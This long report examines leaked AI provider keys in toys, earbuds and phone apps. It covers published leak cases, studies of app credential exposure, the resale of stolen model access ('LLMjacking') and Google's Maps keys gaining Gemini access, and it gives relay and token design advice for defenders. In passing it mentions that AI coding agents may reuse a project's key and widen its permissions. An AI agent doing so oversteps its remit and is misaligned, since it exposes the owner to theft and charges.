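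These were only the toy's replies, not the children's questions, but they still revealed much of what the children had said, because the toy greeted children by name and picked up subjects they had just raised. The r1's spoken answers at ElevenLabs were revealing in the same way. A company that protects recordings of its customers but not its product's replies can still expose what those customers said.

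In a letter from Senator Blackburn's office, the senators also asked why Miko's privacy policy allows it to store biometric data for up to three years after a customer last uses the product. Retention periods matter because a company can't leak data it has already deleted. The exposure through Bondu's open console would have been worse if the audio had still been there.

### The four cases compared

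Taking the provider key off the device would have prevented only the IKKO leak. Rabbit needed to keep its keys out of source code, and Bondu and Miko needed to control who could read the data they stored. A manufacturer that builds a relay has to do both. These cases became public because someone looked for the faults and published them, so they are weak evidence of how many other products have the same faults.

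| Product | Provider key exposed? | Where the weakness was | What it opened up | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit r1 | Yes, for ElevenLabs | Keys in the company's source code, probably for its servers | Past spoken replies, the devices' voices and, through SendGrid, company email | Replaced the keys after Rabbitude went public; later blamed an employee |
| IKKO ActiveBuds | Yes, for OpenAI | Key on the device | Use of OpenAI's models at IKKO's expense | Replaced the key and added a relay that checks the IMEI |
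| Bondu | None reported | Staff console open to any Google account; child profiles open to anyone who guessed an ID | More than 50,000 transcripts, family details and some control of the toys | Closed the console within ten minutes of the full report; fixed the flaws by the next day |
| Miko | None reported | Unsecured dataset | Thousands of replies to children | Took the dataset down after the senators' letter |

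## How common are exposed AI credentials in apps and devices?

Researchers have counted working AI credentials in phone apps, on websites and in public code, but these counts don't cover the firmware of consumer devices. Among phone apps with AI features, between 3% and 12% exposed the provider key, depending on how the researchers chose the apps and searched for keys. Other apps kept the key on a relay that accepted requests from anyone.

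### iPhone apps

Gao and colleagues made the most detailed count. In October 2025 they searched Apple's US App Store for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI writer" and found 5,619 different apps. Because each app had to be installed and tried by hand, they hired six computer science students to screen a random sample of 1,092. The students kept 444 apps and excluded the rest. They could not download 45, and another 63 would not install or start. Another 318 required payment, a registration the students couldn't complete or the user's own AI key, and in the other 222 the students found no AI feature within five minutes.

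A tester then asked each app's AI feature a set question while a computer recorded the phone's traffic. The team's software searched the recordings for strings in the format of provider keys and for replies that looked like a language model's output. When it found a match, it resent the recorded request with a harmless message in place of the original, and counted the app as exposed only if a model answered. By this test, 282 of the 444 apps (64%) were exposed.

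In 54 of the 282 apps, the request contained the provider key. Of these keys, 42 were for OpenAI, seven for Google's Gemini and five for smaller providers. In another 92 apps, the key was on a relay server that required no credential. Gao and colleagues call these 146 apps fully exploitable. The other 136 sent a token, typically a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is signed and states who holds it, what it allows and when it expires. The researchers class these apps as having limited exploitability, because their servers accepted the token when it came from the researchers' computer instead of the phone.

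The 64% figure is easy to misread because the tokens came from the testers' own sessions. An app with a sensible login and a one-hour token would also fail this test if the researchers repeated the request within the hour. Failing that way is a weakness, since nothing ties the token to the phone, but it is much less serious than exposing the provider key. A better figure for apps that any stranger could use freely is 146 of 444 (33%). Provider keys leaked from 54 of the 444 apps (12%).

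Thirty of the 136 also belong with the serious cases because their tokens still worked three months later, mostly because the developers had set no expiry date, set a very distant one or didn't enforce it. Adding these 30 to the 146 gives about 40% of the apps tested.

Most of the exposed apps were obscure. Half had 16 or fewer user ratings, although 15% had more than 1,000 and one had over 2.3 million. The sample leaves out apps that charge before showing their AI features, so the study doesn't show whether those are safer.

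The study's figures by category seem to contradict its overall rate of 64%. Health and fitness apps had the highest rate, at 47% (seven of 15), but the highest category rate can't be below the overall rate. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Of 355 productivity apps, 142 were exposed. If all 355 were among the 444 apps tested, only 89 would be left for the other categories, which contained 140 exposed apps. The category rates must therefore come from a larger group, almost certainly the 1,092 apps in the original sample. The 282 exposed apps are 26% of that sample, a figure Gao and colleagues also give. The paper doesn't state the denominator, but if this is right, the category rates are too low because they include every app the students rejected as if it were safe.

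### Do defences against interception work?

Of the 444 apps, 143 resisted traffic recording. The most common defence was to ignore the phone's proxy setting, which sends web traffic through another computer. Fifty-nine apps used only this defence, and the researchers bypassed it in 48 of them (81%) by capturing the traffic another way. Other apps encrypted their messages a second time, used a different kind of connection or stopped working when they detected the recording.

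Gao and colleagues report that combining defences cut the bypass rate to 7%, "a 7.9x reduction". They bypassed three of the 43 apps with several defences, compared with 55 of the 100 apps with a single defence. The reduction is therefore relative to the 55% rate across all single-defence apps, not the 81%.

Even this comparison is too kind to combinations, because one weak method accounts for most of the failures. Without the apps that only ignored the proxy setting, the researchers bypassed seven of the 41 remaining apps with a single defence, or 17%. With so few apps, the difference between 17% and 7% could easily be chance. (The paper's text gives a 0% bypass rate for extra encryption on its own, while its table gives two of 13. The totals add up only with the table's figure.)

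The bypass rate measures how often one team's recording methods worked, so a low rate also doesn't mean that the credentials were safe. A relay that requires no credential is just as open when its traffic is hard to record. Gao and colleagues therefore treat their count of 282 as a minimum.

The researchers' counts of apps with recordable traffic are inconsistent, with no obvious explanation. They say that 85 apps resisted every attempt at interception, which would leave 359 apps with traffic they could record, but they also report recording traffic from 427 apps and finding possible credentials in 421. The main result of 282 exposed apps is possible with either count, so it doesn't depend on which is right.

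### Android apps

Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Scout*, examined 181 Android apps by hand to see whether an outsider could get round the limits a developer had placed on the app's AI. They succeeded in 127, or 70%. This is similar to the iPhone figure but measures something broader, since a limit could be as minor as the maximum length of a question. Of the 68 apps with a maximum length, 63 enforced it only in the text box on the screen. Eleven of the 181 apps (6%) exposed their credentials for an outside AI provider, about half the rate in the iPhone study.

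The team then built a tool that automated the work and ran it on 2,950 apps whose descriptions suggested they used a language model. The tool first searched each app's code for credentials to ten AI services. If that failed, it opened the app, asked the AI for the capitals of three countries and studied the traffic. It counted an app as vulnerable only if a program running outside the app could get the right capitals from the same model. It found 120 vulnerable apps, or 4%.

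In 65 cases the tool found a working hard-coded credential in the code, including 27 for OpenAI. It found another 13 keys in network traffic. Some developers had disguised these in the code, and others had the app fetch the key from a server while running. Together these make 78 keys, equal to 2.6% of the apps if each came from a different one. (The 65 successes from code and 61 from traffic add up to 126, not 120. An app with keys for two services might count twice, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

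The 4% rate for Android apps and the 64% rate for iPhone apps aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Android apps are safer. The Android tool had to find each app's AI feature automatically and often failed. When the researchers found the feature by hand in 40 apps, the tool completed the attack on 18 more. The Android test also started from apps that only seemed to use AI, whereas the students had confirmed a working AI feature in all 444 iPhone apps.

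Of the 65 credentials in app code, 22 shared a cause. They belonged to keyboard apps that used a software kit from a company called Tappa. The kit's sample code put the key directly in the app, and developers often copied it without realising that the key also gave access to a language model. Every app in the sample that used the kit was vulnerable.

### Searches beyond AI apps

Some larger studies cover credentials of every kind. Most of the apps or websites they search may not use AI, so they are a poor measure of how often AI products leak keys, but they show that exposed credentials are widespread.

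Strings that look like keys often don't work. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found about two million candidate keys for 14 services on the web, but only 1,748 worked. Most of the rest were harmless strings that happened to resemble GitHub tokens. OpenAI keys have a more distinctive format, but only 181 of 1,037 candidates worked. Most of the others appeared to be real keys that had been revoked or replaced.

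Demir and colleagues searched a September 2025 crawl of the front pages of 9.3 million web domains, including the scripts each page loaded. They used TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner, which recognises the formats of hundreds of credentials, and tested each candidate with a harmless request to its provider. The 181 working OpenAI keys were on 256 sites. Of all the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles, the combined files that a build system produces from a developer's code. Several site owners explained that the build had copied private settings into a public file, much as happened with the GitHub token in Hanwha's camera firmware. A search of the original source code would have missed these exposures.

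*Leaky Apps*, a 2025 study included in Schmidt's doctoral thesis *Hidden Dangers* (University of Vienna, 2026), looked for exposed credentials in phone apps in general. Schmidt and two colleagues took 10,331 apps that existed for both iPhone and Android, some popular and some chosen at random, and unpacked both versions. They searched every file with TruffleHog and some extra patterns, and checked each plausible credential with a single request to the service. They found 416 working credentials for 65 services. Developers had included some deliberately because the app needed them, while others were in files left over from development. The iPhone versions were more likely to expose secrets, even though Apple encrypts the apps it distributes.

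*How far are app secrets from being stolen* (2025) reports 3,711 different exploitable secrets collected from Android apps. Neither this total nor Schmidt's 416 is a count of AI keys.

Public code contains far more exposed credentials. The Hacker News' *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Credentials Found Exposed in Public Gitee Repositories* (2026) describes a scan of 7.25 million repositories on Gitee, a Chinese service similar to GitHub. Ben Zimmermann, an independent researcher, ran TruffleHog and a second scanner over them and kept only the credentials that the issuing services accepted. These included 3,170 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, 1,489 for Zhipu's AI platform and 1,348 for OpenAI, which together make up 23% of the total.

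*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (Truffle Security, 2026) reports the largest count, with 543,699 working credentials in 224 million repositories. That is about 2.4 per thousand repositories, compared with 3.6 on Gitee. The comparison is rough because Zimmermann's Gitee search included old versions of the code, while Truffle Security searched only the current version. Many repositories are hobby projects or coursework that never became products.

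These scans have some of the same blind spots. TruffleHog can miss an obfuscated key. One site owner told Demir and colleagues that it had disguised its keys mainly to stop scanning tools from flagging them, so the counts probably miss some developers who knew their keys were exposed.

### How long do the credentials keep working?

Gao and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of all 282 exposed apps and repeated their recorded requests 90 days later. They say that 28% of the apps had fixed it and 72% "remained exploitable", but their results support a much lower figure than 72%.

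| Result after 90 days | Fully exploitable apps | Apps with limited exploitability | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A model still answered | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| The server refused the request | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| The server reported a usage limit | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Nothing answered at that address | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| The server gave another error | 27 | 19 | 46 |
| Total | 146 | 136 | 282 |

The 72% includes every app except the 78 refusals. Only 66 apps (23% of the total) demonstrably still worked. Of the other apps in the 72%, 83 had become unreachable, perhaps because the developer had shut the service down, and 55 returned a usage limit or some other error. A usage limit may mean that the credential is still valid but the account has run out of allowance, so a few more of these apps may still have been exposed.

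The 28% figure overstates how many apps were fixed. In 51 of the 78 apps counted as fixed, the server had only rejected an expired token, which it would presumably have done without any warning from the researchers. The other 27 are clearer fixes, in which 15 developers revoked their provider keys and 12 added authentication to an open relay. These 27 make up 18% of the fully exploitable apps.

Open relays seem to have been harder to fix than exposed keys. Of the 92 relays that required no credential, 31 still responded after three months, while at most five of the 54 apps with exposed provider keys still got a response. A developer can revoke a key in the provider's settings, though the app will stop working until it has a new route to the model. Protecting an open relay requires changing both the server and the app.

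Ibrahim and colleagues also had mixed results when they contacted Android developers. Many didn't reply or thought the problem was unimportant, and the researchers could confirm improvements in only 16 apps. One developer ignored the warning for months, then asked for help after an attack cost them money.

Website owners responded faster, but often incompletely. Demir and colleagues found that credentials had been on public pages for an average of 12 months, ranging from one month to five years. Two weeks after the researchers sent their warnings, the number of exposures had fallen by half, and the number for OpenAI keys had fallen from 153 to 44. But owners had revoked only about 26% of the working credentials across all services, and a key deleted from a page still works for anyone who copied it unless it is revoked.

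After almost six months, the number of working credentials had fallen further, from 1,175 before the warnings to 660, but the number of exposures on web pages had risen again, from 706 to 1,019. Demir and colleagues think owners had put credentials back by accident. This seems plausible, since a faulty build will copy a secret into the next version unless somebody fixes the build.

Schmidt found that app developers also confused deleting a credential with revoking it. When the team downloaded new versions of the apps in October 2024, developers who had removed a credential had often left it working, so anyone with the older version could still use it.

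When Truffle Security tested the GitHub credentials in July 2026, half had been in public code for at least 784 days. The sample contains only keys that nobody had revoked in the 11 months since the crawl ended, so this figure doesn't represent the typical life of a leaked key. Still, it shows that a manufacturer can't count on someone else to notice a leaked key and disable it. Zimmermann sent lists to the vendors with the most exposed keys on Gitee, but had not confirmed any revocations when he published.

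### Do the app results apply to devices?

The iPhone study probably missed most companion apps. It searched for the names of AI models and phrases such as "AI assistant", which the description of a toy's app might not include. Even if such an app had entered the sample, a student without the toy might well have found no AI feature in five minutes and rejected the app.

The other studies contain little evidence about devices. In a separate chapter, Schmidt analysed the companion apps of smart-home devices and found message servers that let anyone connect without authentication, but the chapter covers how the apps communicate, not AI keys. Schmidt also found build scripts left in iRobot's iPhone app, but they contained no credentials because the developers had kept those in environment variables on the build machine. Demir and colleagues found a website that exposed the GitHub token of a firmware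 developer whose radio software is used in toys and drones. The token was not in the devices themselves, but it would have let a stranger alter the firmware.

The search of Hanwha's firmware comes closest to a count of exposed credentials in devices, but it covered only one company's cameras, so it provides almost no evidence about AI toys or earbuds.

Exposed provider keys may be less common in devices than in apps. Anyone can publish an AI app in a few weeks, and many of the exposed apps had few ratings, which suggests they were small projects. A company that makes a physical product has to pay for parts, manufacturing and stock before it sells anything. It often needs a server for accounts and updates anyway, so adding a relay takes less extra work. But IKKO still shipped its OpenAI key in earbuds that cost more than $300, and a small brand that buys finished firmware may have no more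 security expertise than the developer of a small app.

Relays are harder to secure for toys than for phone apps. A plush toy can't use the logins and app checks available to a phone app, so the manufacturer has to build another way for the toy to identify itself. If a third of the iPhone developers who had exposed their AI service left the relay open, toymakers probably don't do much better.

The share of AI devices that contain a provider key is probably below the 12% found in iPhone apps, while badly protected relays may be at least as common. Both are guesses based on how companies build these products, and a few clusters of devices with the same supplier could make the first one wrong.

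A direct count would not be very expensive. If one in ten AI toys exposed a provider key, and the toys came from unrelated suppliers, researchers who tested 30 models would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. At $70 each, the price of Witpaw, 30 toys would cost about $2,100, although taking them apart would also take a good deal of time.

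## What can a stranger do with a leaked key, and who pays?

Someone who finds a provider key in a toy can use an AI model for free, and the toy's manufacturer gets the bill. What else they can do depends on the key's scope (the services and actions it permits) and on what the manufacturer stores in its provider account.

### The kinds of harm

Anyone with a working key to a paid model can make requests that the key's owner is charged for. The key's scope affects only how large the charges can get. A talking bear needs short replies from a fairly cheap model, but a thief with an unrestricted key can use the most expensive model the provider sells. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes a case in which an attacker chose premium models and ran them at high volume.

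A thief can also silence every toy that shares the key by using up the quota, the provider's limit on how much a customer can use in a given time. Leon warns that this could shut down the key owner's Gemini service entirely. It takes no special permissions, and someone with no use for the model's output could do it just to cause damage.

Whether a stranger can read stored data depends on the key's scope. A manufacturer might upload a character's backstory or a set of bedtime stories for the model to draw on, and a leak of these would be embarrassing but not dangerous. A leak of children's profiles would be much worse. Auth0, a company that sells login software, makes a similar point about keys connected to custom models, internal prompts or sensitive data. A key that can only request new replies exposes none of this, even if the account also contains past conversations.

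If a toy sends its system prompt with each request, anyone who intercepts a request can read the prompt, whatever the key's scope. Someone who copies the key from a forum post doesn't get the prompt unless it is also stored in the account. A competitor could use a leaked prompt to imitate the toy's character, and anyone could search the prompt's safety rules for gaps. Revoking the key doesn't stop people from using a prompt they already have.

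Changing what a toy says is harder. The provider normally answers each request separately, so a thief's conversation doesn't affect the toy's. The exception is when all the devices rely on a shared setting in the account, such as the synthetic voices that the Rabbit r1 took from ElevenLabs. A stored prompt or a customised model would be a similar weak point if the key allowed changes to it. Toys don't need to edit these settings, so a manufacturer can remove that permission without affecting how they work.

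Finally, the provider might suspend the manufacturer's account. It can't easily tell a thief's requests from the manufacturer's, so if a thief uses a toy company's key to write malware, the requests appear to come from the company. Limiting the key's scope doesn't help much if the toy lets children ask anything, because the thief can then do the same. None of the billing cases below includes a report of a suspension, so this risk is inferred from how accounts work.

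### The trade in stolen access

This kind of theft is commonly called LLMjacking, from "large language model" (LLM) and "hijacking". The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term and defines it as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, programming interfaces or exposed endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests). The definition therefore covers unauthorised use through a relay open to anyone as well as through a stolen key.

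Researchers first documented these attacks in mid-2024, when Sysdig estimated that one could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At first, attackers used models the victim had already enabled. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig found later that year that attackers were enabling models themselves, and estimated that using Claude 3 Opus, an expensive model at the time, could cost the victim over $100,000 a day.

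By 2026 victims were actually losing such amounts. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled that year. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google's main figures. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport.

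TechRadar goes further, saying costs can reach "six digits in six minutes". That would be at least $1 million an hour, and nothing TechRadar quotes from Google supports that rate. Muncaster quotes Google as saying that large charges can build up "in a matter of hours".

Some thieves use the models, and others sell access to them. Google calls the resellers "LLM Mixers". They pool stolen credentials behind one server, measure what each subscriber uses and hide where the requests come from. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) names one such service, Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Google believes it runs on stolen keys. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes what seems to be the same service and says it left one victim with almost $1 million in model costs.

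At $60 a month, a reseller would need nearly 16,700 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. The reseller probably earned much less than the victim lost. Reselling can still be profitable because the reseller doesn't pay for the access it sells, which also gives it little reason to economise.

Sugue also reports that in one case attackers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. This might not look suspicious to a toymaker, which could see similar traffic on Christmas morning if 50,000 of its bears sent ten questions each.

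Resellers don't always need keys. Techzine describes a campaign, which Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which criminals searched for exposed AI servers, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Developers whose relays required no credential in the study by Gao and colleagues could be targeted in the same way.

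According to David, the attackers in Google's report mostly got in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, such as service account keys and active login sessions. One group collected AI keys from public code on GitHub. Neither method involves taking apart a device such as a toy, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to consumer devices.

Cloud credentials can also do more than most provider keys. TechRadar quotes Google's account of a group that tried to create additional keys and enable new services in its victims' projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. In several incidents, the victim had never used the AI service before the attackers enabled it. A key that can only request replies from a model can't be used to create keys or enable services, so the largest losses in Google's report probably overstate the danger from an ordinary key in a toy. But a toy's key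 can still end up in the same market once someone posts it online, because resellers have no reason to care where it came from.

A leaked key can harm people other than the account's owner. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that securing these accounts would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Criminals use AI models to research victims and write malware, and stolen access lets them do this without paying.

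### How quickly the bill grows

A simple formula gives the loss:

loss = average spending per hour × hours until someone stops it

In the Gemini theft that Truffle Security cites, the developer reported $82,314 in charges over 48 hours. At the average rate, stopping the thief after one hour would have limited the loss to about $1,715. The full bill equals the retail price of about 1,176 Witpaw toys at $70 each, before the cost of parts.

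The table applies the same rate to other delays and compares it with $100,000 a day, which the worst incidents in Google's report exceeded.

| When someone stops the use | Loss at $1,715 an hour | Loss at $100,000 a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| After one hour | $1,715 | about $4,200 |
| After 12 hours, the next morning | about $20,600 | $50,000 |
| After 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | about $103,000 | $250,000 |
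| After 30 days, when the monthly bill arrives | about $1.2 million | $3 million |

The last row is extreme but plausible. A quota, a declined payment or an alert would often stop the use sooner, but Truffle Security says it heard from developers who had no warning until the charges arrived. One wrote in the company's online community that an attacker had run up a $1 million bill, and a small business owner in Canada reported a $10,000 bill. These are the victims' own accounts, and people with small losses are less likely to write to a security company, so they don't show what a typical theft costs.

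The thief mostly determines how much a leaked key adds to the charges each hour, within whatever limits the provider and the account impose. The manufacturer has more influence over how many hours the misuse lasts. A small toy company with nobody watching its usage at weekends could lose more than a larger company whose key leaked on the same day.

### How Google's map keys became AI keys

Some of the developers who got these bills had published an older Google key that only later began to work for Gemini, so they had not been careless with an AI key.

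Suppose a toymaker puts a map on its website to show which shops sell its bears, and pastes its Google Maps key into the page, as Google's instructions require. Two years later, one of its engineers switches on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try out a talking bear. The Maps key now works for Gemini too. Leon found that Google asked for no confirmation and sent no email when this happened.

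This happened for two reasons. Google used one type of key both to identify a project in public and to grant access to private services. It also made new keys unrestricted by default, so a key worked for every service in the project, including any switched on later. A key that its owner had restricted to Maps didn't gain access to Gemini. Google's console showed a warning about unauthorised use when someone created an unrestricted key, but the developer had to connect that warning to a service that might not yet exist.

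The 2,863 vulnerable keys Leon found on public websites belonged to major financial institutions, security companies and recruiting firms, among others. Google's own engineers had made the same mistake, which is good evidence that the design was at fault, not just a few inattentive customers.

Phone apps contain many more Google keys. PPC Land reports that the mobile security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found hard-coded Google keys in 39.5% of them, or nearly 99,000. Quokka counted only a little over 35,000 different keys, so many apps must share one. The figures don't show how many of the keys worked for Gemini, because Quokka's total would include keys restricted to Maps and keys from projects that never enabled Gemini. The security company CloudSEK also examined Android apps.

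Leon reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. This answer has some merit, because an unrestricted key is supposed to work without restrictions, and customers could have added them. But Google had spent years telling developers that these keys weren't secrets, and Google itself changed what the keys could do.

Leon objected and sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug, raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini. In January it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning a credential had gained powers it should not have had. Truffle Security published the findings in February 2026, after the usual 90-day disclosure period, while Google was still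 working on the underlying cause.

### Keeping public and secret keys apart

Leon proposes using different keys for different purposes. A publishable key identifies a customer or project and can safely appear on a web page. A secret key grants access to something valuable and belongs on a server. A provider that keeps the two types separate can open a new service to secret keys without making any published key more dangerous.

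It also helps if keys for different services look different. *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from Abbi Labs, which sells website scans, explains that Google's keys for Firebase, Maps and Gemini all had the same format. A developer who found one in a web page had to check its settings to learn whether it was harmless. The guide says AI coding tools make the confusion worse, because an agent asked to add an AI feature may reuse the project's Firebase key and extend its permissions.

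A device manufacturer can apply the same separation in its own account. If a gadget must contain a public key for a service like maps, the manufacturer can put that key in a separate project, restrict it to that service and never enable anything else there. If an engineer then enables Gemini in another project to try out a new feature, the keys in gadgets already sold won't gain access to it.

### The repair, and devices already sold

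Google fixed the problem in stages. On 7 May 2026 the Gemini API began blocking unrestricted keys that nobody had used for a long time. Google also began requiring at least one restriction on new keys created in its cloud console. According to Abbi Labs, from 28 May Google's website for Gemini developers, AI Studio, issued only the new authorization keys (auth keys), which by default work only with Gemini. On 19 June the API stopped accepting any unrestricted keys. Google told developers the purpose was to prevent "unauthorized usage and billing risks".

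A manufacturer with a Gemini key in its firmware could handle the June change by restricting the key in Google's console, and the same key would continue to work in every toy. If the manufacturer had missed the notice, its toys would have stopped answering, but it could have fixed them all remotely.

The cut-off planned for September 2026 also covers restricted standard keys. DoiT, a cloud services company, told customers that restricting a key only "buys time until September". After that, each toy would need an update to install a new key. A toy without a working update system would permanently lose access to Gemini.

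It isn't clear whether Google kept to this date. In early September its documentation still said that the API "will reject" standard keys. Abbi Labs updated its guide on 29 November and still recommended restricting an old key as one way to fix failing Gemini requests. That wouldn't work if Google had already cut off every standard key. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the guide draws on Google's documentation and may be repeating an old version of it. A manufacturer that has sold devices with standard keys would be unwise to count on a delay.

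Even a toy that can receive updates may have trouble with the new keys. In the forum thread *Account restricted to AQ. keys requesting AIza key restoration*, Google's staff confirmed that AI Studio would now create only auth keys and asked developers to report incompatible software. A user in a similar thread, *Account restricted to AQ. prefix keys*, guessed that some older programs were rejecting valid auth keys because they checked for the old format. The guess was about desktop software, but firmware with the same check would also reject the new keys, and the manufacturer would have to replace the firmware as well as the key.

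An auth key also doesn't make it safe to put a provider key in a toy, because it is still a bearer credential. Google says it can quickly block auth keys that it detects as leaked. That would limit the bill but also silence every toy with that key, perhaps before the manufacturer knew about the leak. A smaller problem is that Google's usage figures for service accounts leave out requests made with auth keys, so a manufacturer that watched only those figures would miss the theft.

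Firebase's App Check rule creates a similar problem for old phone apps. Firerun reports that the rule also blocks versions already released without App Check, and that Firebase tells developers to move users to a newer version as soon as possible. Phone owners can usually get the new version from an app store, but the owner of a plush toy depends on whatever update system the manufacturer built, if any.

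A manufacturer that uses a relay avoids most of this trouble because it can replace the provider key on its server without updating the toys.

### Refunds and liability

The provider charges the account that the key belongs to, so the manufacturer pays for the thief's use unless the provider agrees to cancel the charges. There is little public information about how often providers agree. Truffle Security doesn't say whether Google cancelled any of the three bills it describes. Google's checklist for leaked Gemini keys covers replacing the key, disabling the old one and checking billing records for unauthorised activity, but doesn't mention refunds.

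David's advice that companies treat AI keys like credit cards is sensible for storing them, but the comparison fails when someone steals one. US law generally limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. A company with an AI account has no similarly well-known protection and depends mainly on its contract and the provider's goodwill.

Some victims have a stronger case than others for disputing the bill. A developer who published a map key following Google's instructions, and was later billed for Gemini use as a result, can point out that Google classified the cause as a bug. A toymaker that put a Gemini key in its firmware has a much weaker argument, since Google tells developers in its documentation not to put keys in apps that run on users' devices. If a supplier wrote the firmware without telling the brand what was in it, the brand might try to recover the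 money from the supplier, but the provider would still bill whoever held the account.

The toy's owner doesn't receive a bill for the stolen use, but may still be harmed by it. If a bill of $82,314 put a small toymaker out of business, its customers' toys would stop talking, and the provider would owe those customers nothing under its contract with the toymaker, because they never signed it.

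## How can the provider's key be kept off the device?

A manufacturer can keep its provider key on a server that either relays every question to the provider or gives each toy a short-lived token for connecting to the provider directly. It can also ask each owner to supply a key instead of using its own.

### What a relay does with each request

When a child asks a talking bear a question, the bear sends the recording to the manufacturer's relay, along with a credential that works only there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper about relays between AI agents and providers, describes the basic steps. The relay authenticates the caller, chooses a provider account, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then passes back the reply as it arrives and records how much the caller used.

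Before forwarding a request, a toymaker's relay has to identify the bear that sent it (authentication) and check whether that bear may use the service today (entitlement). The owner's subscription may have lapsed, or the manufacturer may have blocked the bear because someone copied its credential.

The relay should also limit how often each bear can send a question and how long recordings and replies can be. These limits have to be on the server. Among the Android apps Ibrahim and colleagues examined, nearly all that set a maximum question length enforced it only in the app's interface, where an outsider could bypass it.

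Even a generous daily limit makes a stolen credential much less useful to a thief. In the attack that Sugue described, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. If a relay had allowed each bear 200 questions a day, the thieves would have needed the credentials of 2,500 bears. The relay also needs a limit for the whole fleet, in case a fault lets a stranger pose as any bear. With only the individual limit, a stranger posing as 50,000 bears could ask ten million questions a day.

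The relay then builds the request to the provider. The bear should send only the child's words, and the relay should choose the model, add the system prompt and set the maximum length of the reply. Gao and colleagues describe a small iPhone chat app in which the phone set all of these. Anyone who found the app's relay could replace the developer's instructions with their own and use it as a general AI service.

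The relay adds the provider key only at this point. It should fetch the key from a secrets manager, not from its source code, where Rabbit had left its keys. The relay can also filter the reply and remove details the toy doesn't need. One relay in the iPhone study passed on the names of the developer's OpenAI organization and project, which don't give anyone access but which it had no reason to send.

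Finally, the relay logs which bear made the request, when, and how much it used. The provider sees only one customer, so this log may be the manufacturer's only way to trace a large bill to a particular bear. The log doesn't have to include what the child said.

### Relays that check nothing

If a relay accepts requests from anyone, then anyone can use the AI service at the manufacturer's expense, because the relay adds the provider key to every request. When Gao and colleagues sent the chat app's relay a test message without any credential, it returned a full reply from an OpenAI model, billed to the developer. The relay still did this ninety days after the researchers warned the developer. The developer had followed the usual advice to move the key to a server, which may be why the problem was easy to overlook.

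Hosting a relay on a ready-made cloud platform such as Firebase doesn't seem to make developers more likely to require a credential. Among the exposed apps, 29 of the 67 with relays on such platforms required none, compared with 63 of the 155 with relays on developers' own servers.

A manufacturer might try to close an open relay by giving every toy the same password. This would keep out people who had found only the relay's address, but the password would be another hard-coded credential, and a single buyer could make it public. A shared password is still better than a shared provider key, because the relay's limits and fixed instructions apply to everyone who uses the relay.

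### JSON Web Tokens that don't expire

Many relays ask for a JSON Web Token, like those in the iPhone study. The relay checks the signature to confirm that the developer's login server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. The relay also has to compare the token's expiry time with its own clock, because the signature remains valid after the token expires.

Developers get this wrong in several ways. Gao and colleagues looked into the 30 apps whose recorded tokens still worked three months later. Thirteen used fixed tokens with no means of expiring, and five issued JWTs without an expiry date. Another six set lifetimes of at least 100 days. In five more, the token had a suitable expiry date but the server accepted it afterwards anyway. (The researchers classify the last app's token as short-lived, which is odd for a token that still worked.)

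The token with the longest lifetime came from an app with more than 100,000 user ratings. The developer had signed it properly but set it to expire in 2125, a hundred years after issue. Another app set its tokens to expire after a sensible one hour, but its server accepted a token 128 days after it had expired. Enforcing the one-hour limit might have achieved little, since the app also used anonymous login, which issues tokens without asking users who they are. A stranger could probably have requested a new token.

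A toy bear should still work after six months in a cupboard, without the child having to log in. The manufacturer can make this possible without a long-lived token by using two credentials. The bear stores a long-term credential that it uses only to identify itself to the login server, which gives it a token that lasts an hour each time it wakes up. Someone who copies only the token can use it for an hour at most. The server checks whether the token has expired, so this works even if the bear's clock is wrong.

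Short lifetimes also make mistakes easier to repair. A relay that checks only the signature and expiry date cannot cancel one token early. If a hundred-year token leaks, the developer has to keep a list of cancelled tokens or change the signing key, which would invalidate everyone else's tokens too.

### The risk in gateway software

A manufacturer can use an existing relay instead of writing its own. LiteLLM, for example, is a free, open-source gateway, which is relay software that connects a company's applications to more than 100 AI providers. The company enters its provider keys once, and the gateway manages users, budgets and logs. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in data from the security company Wiz. A small manufacturer might choose software like this, although none of the recent reports about LiteLLM's flaws mentions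 a toymaker.

The drawback of a gateway is that someone who takes it over may get every provider key stored on it. LiteLLM protects these keys with a master key, which is the administrator's credential. Its setup guide includes an example master key and tells operators to replace it before any real use. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz scanned 3,074 gateways on the public internet in February 2026 and found that 294 accepted the example. Of these, 191 had no master key set and would have accepted any value, while the other 103 still used the example.

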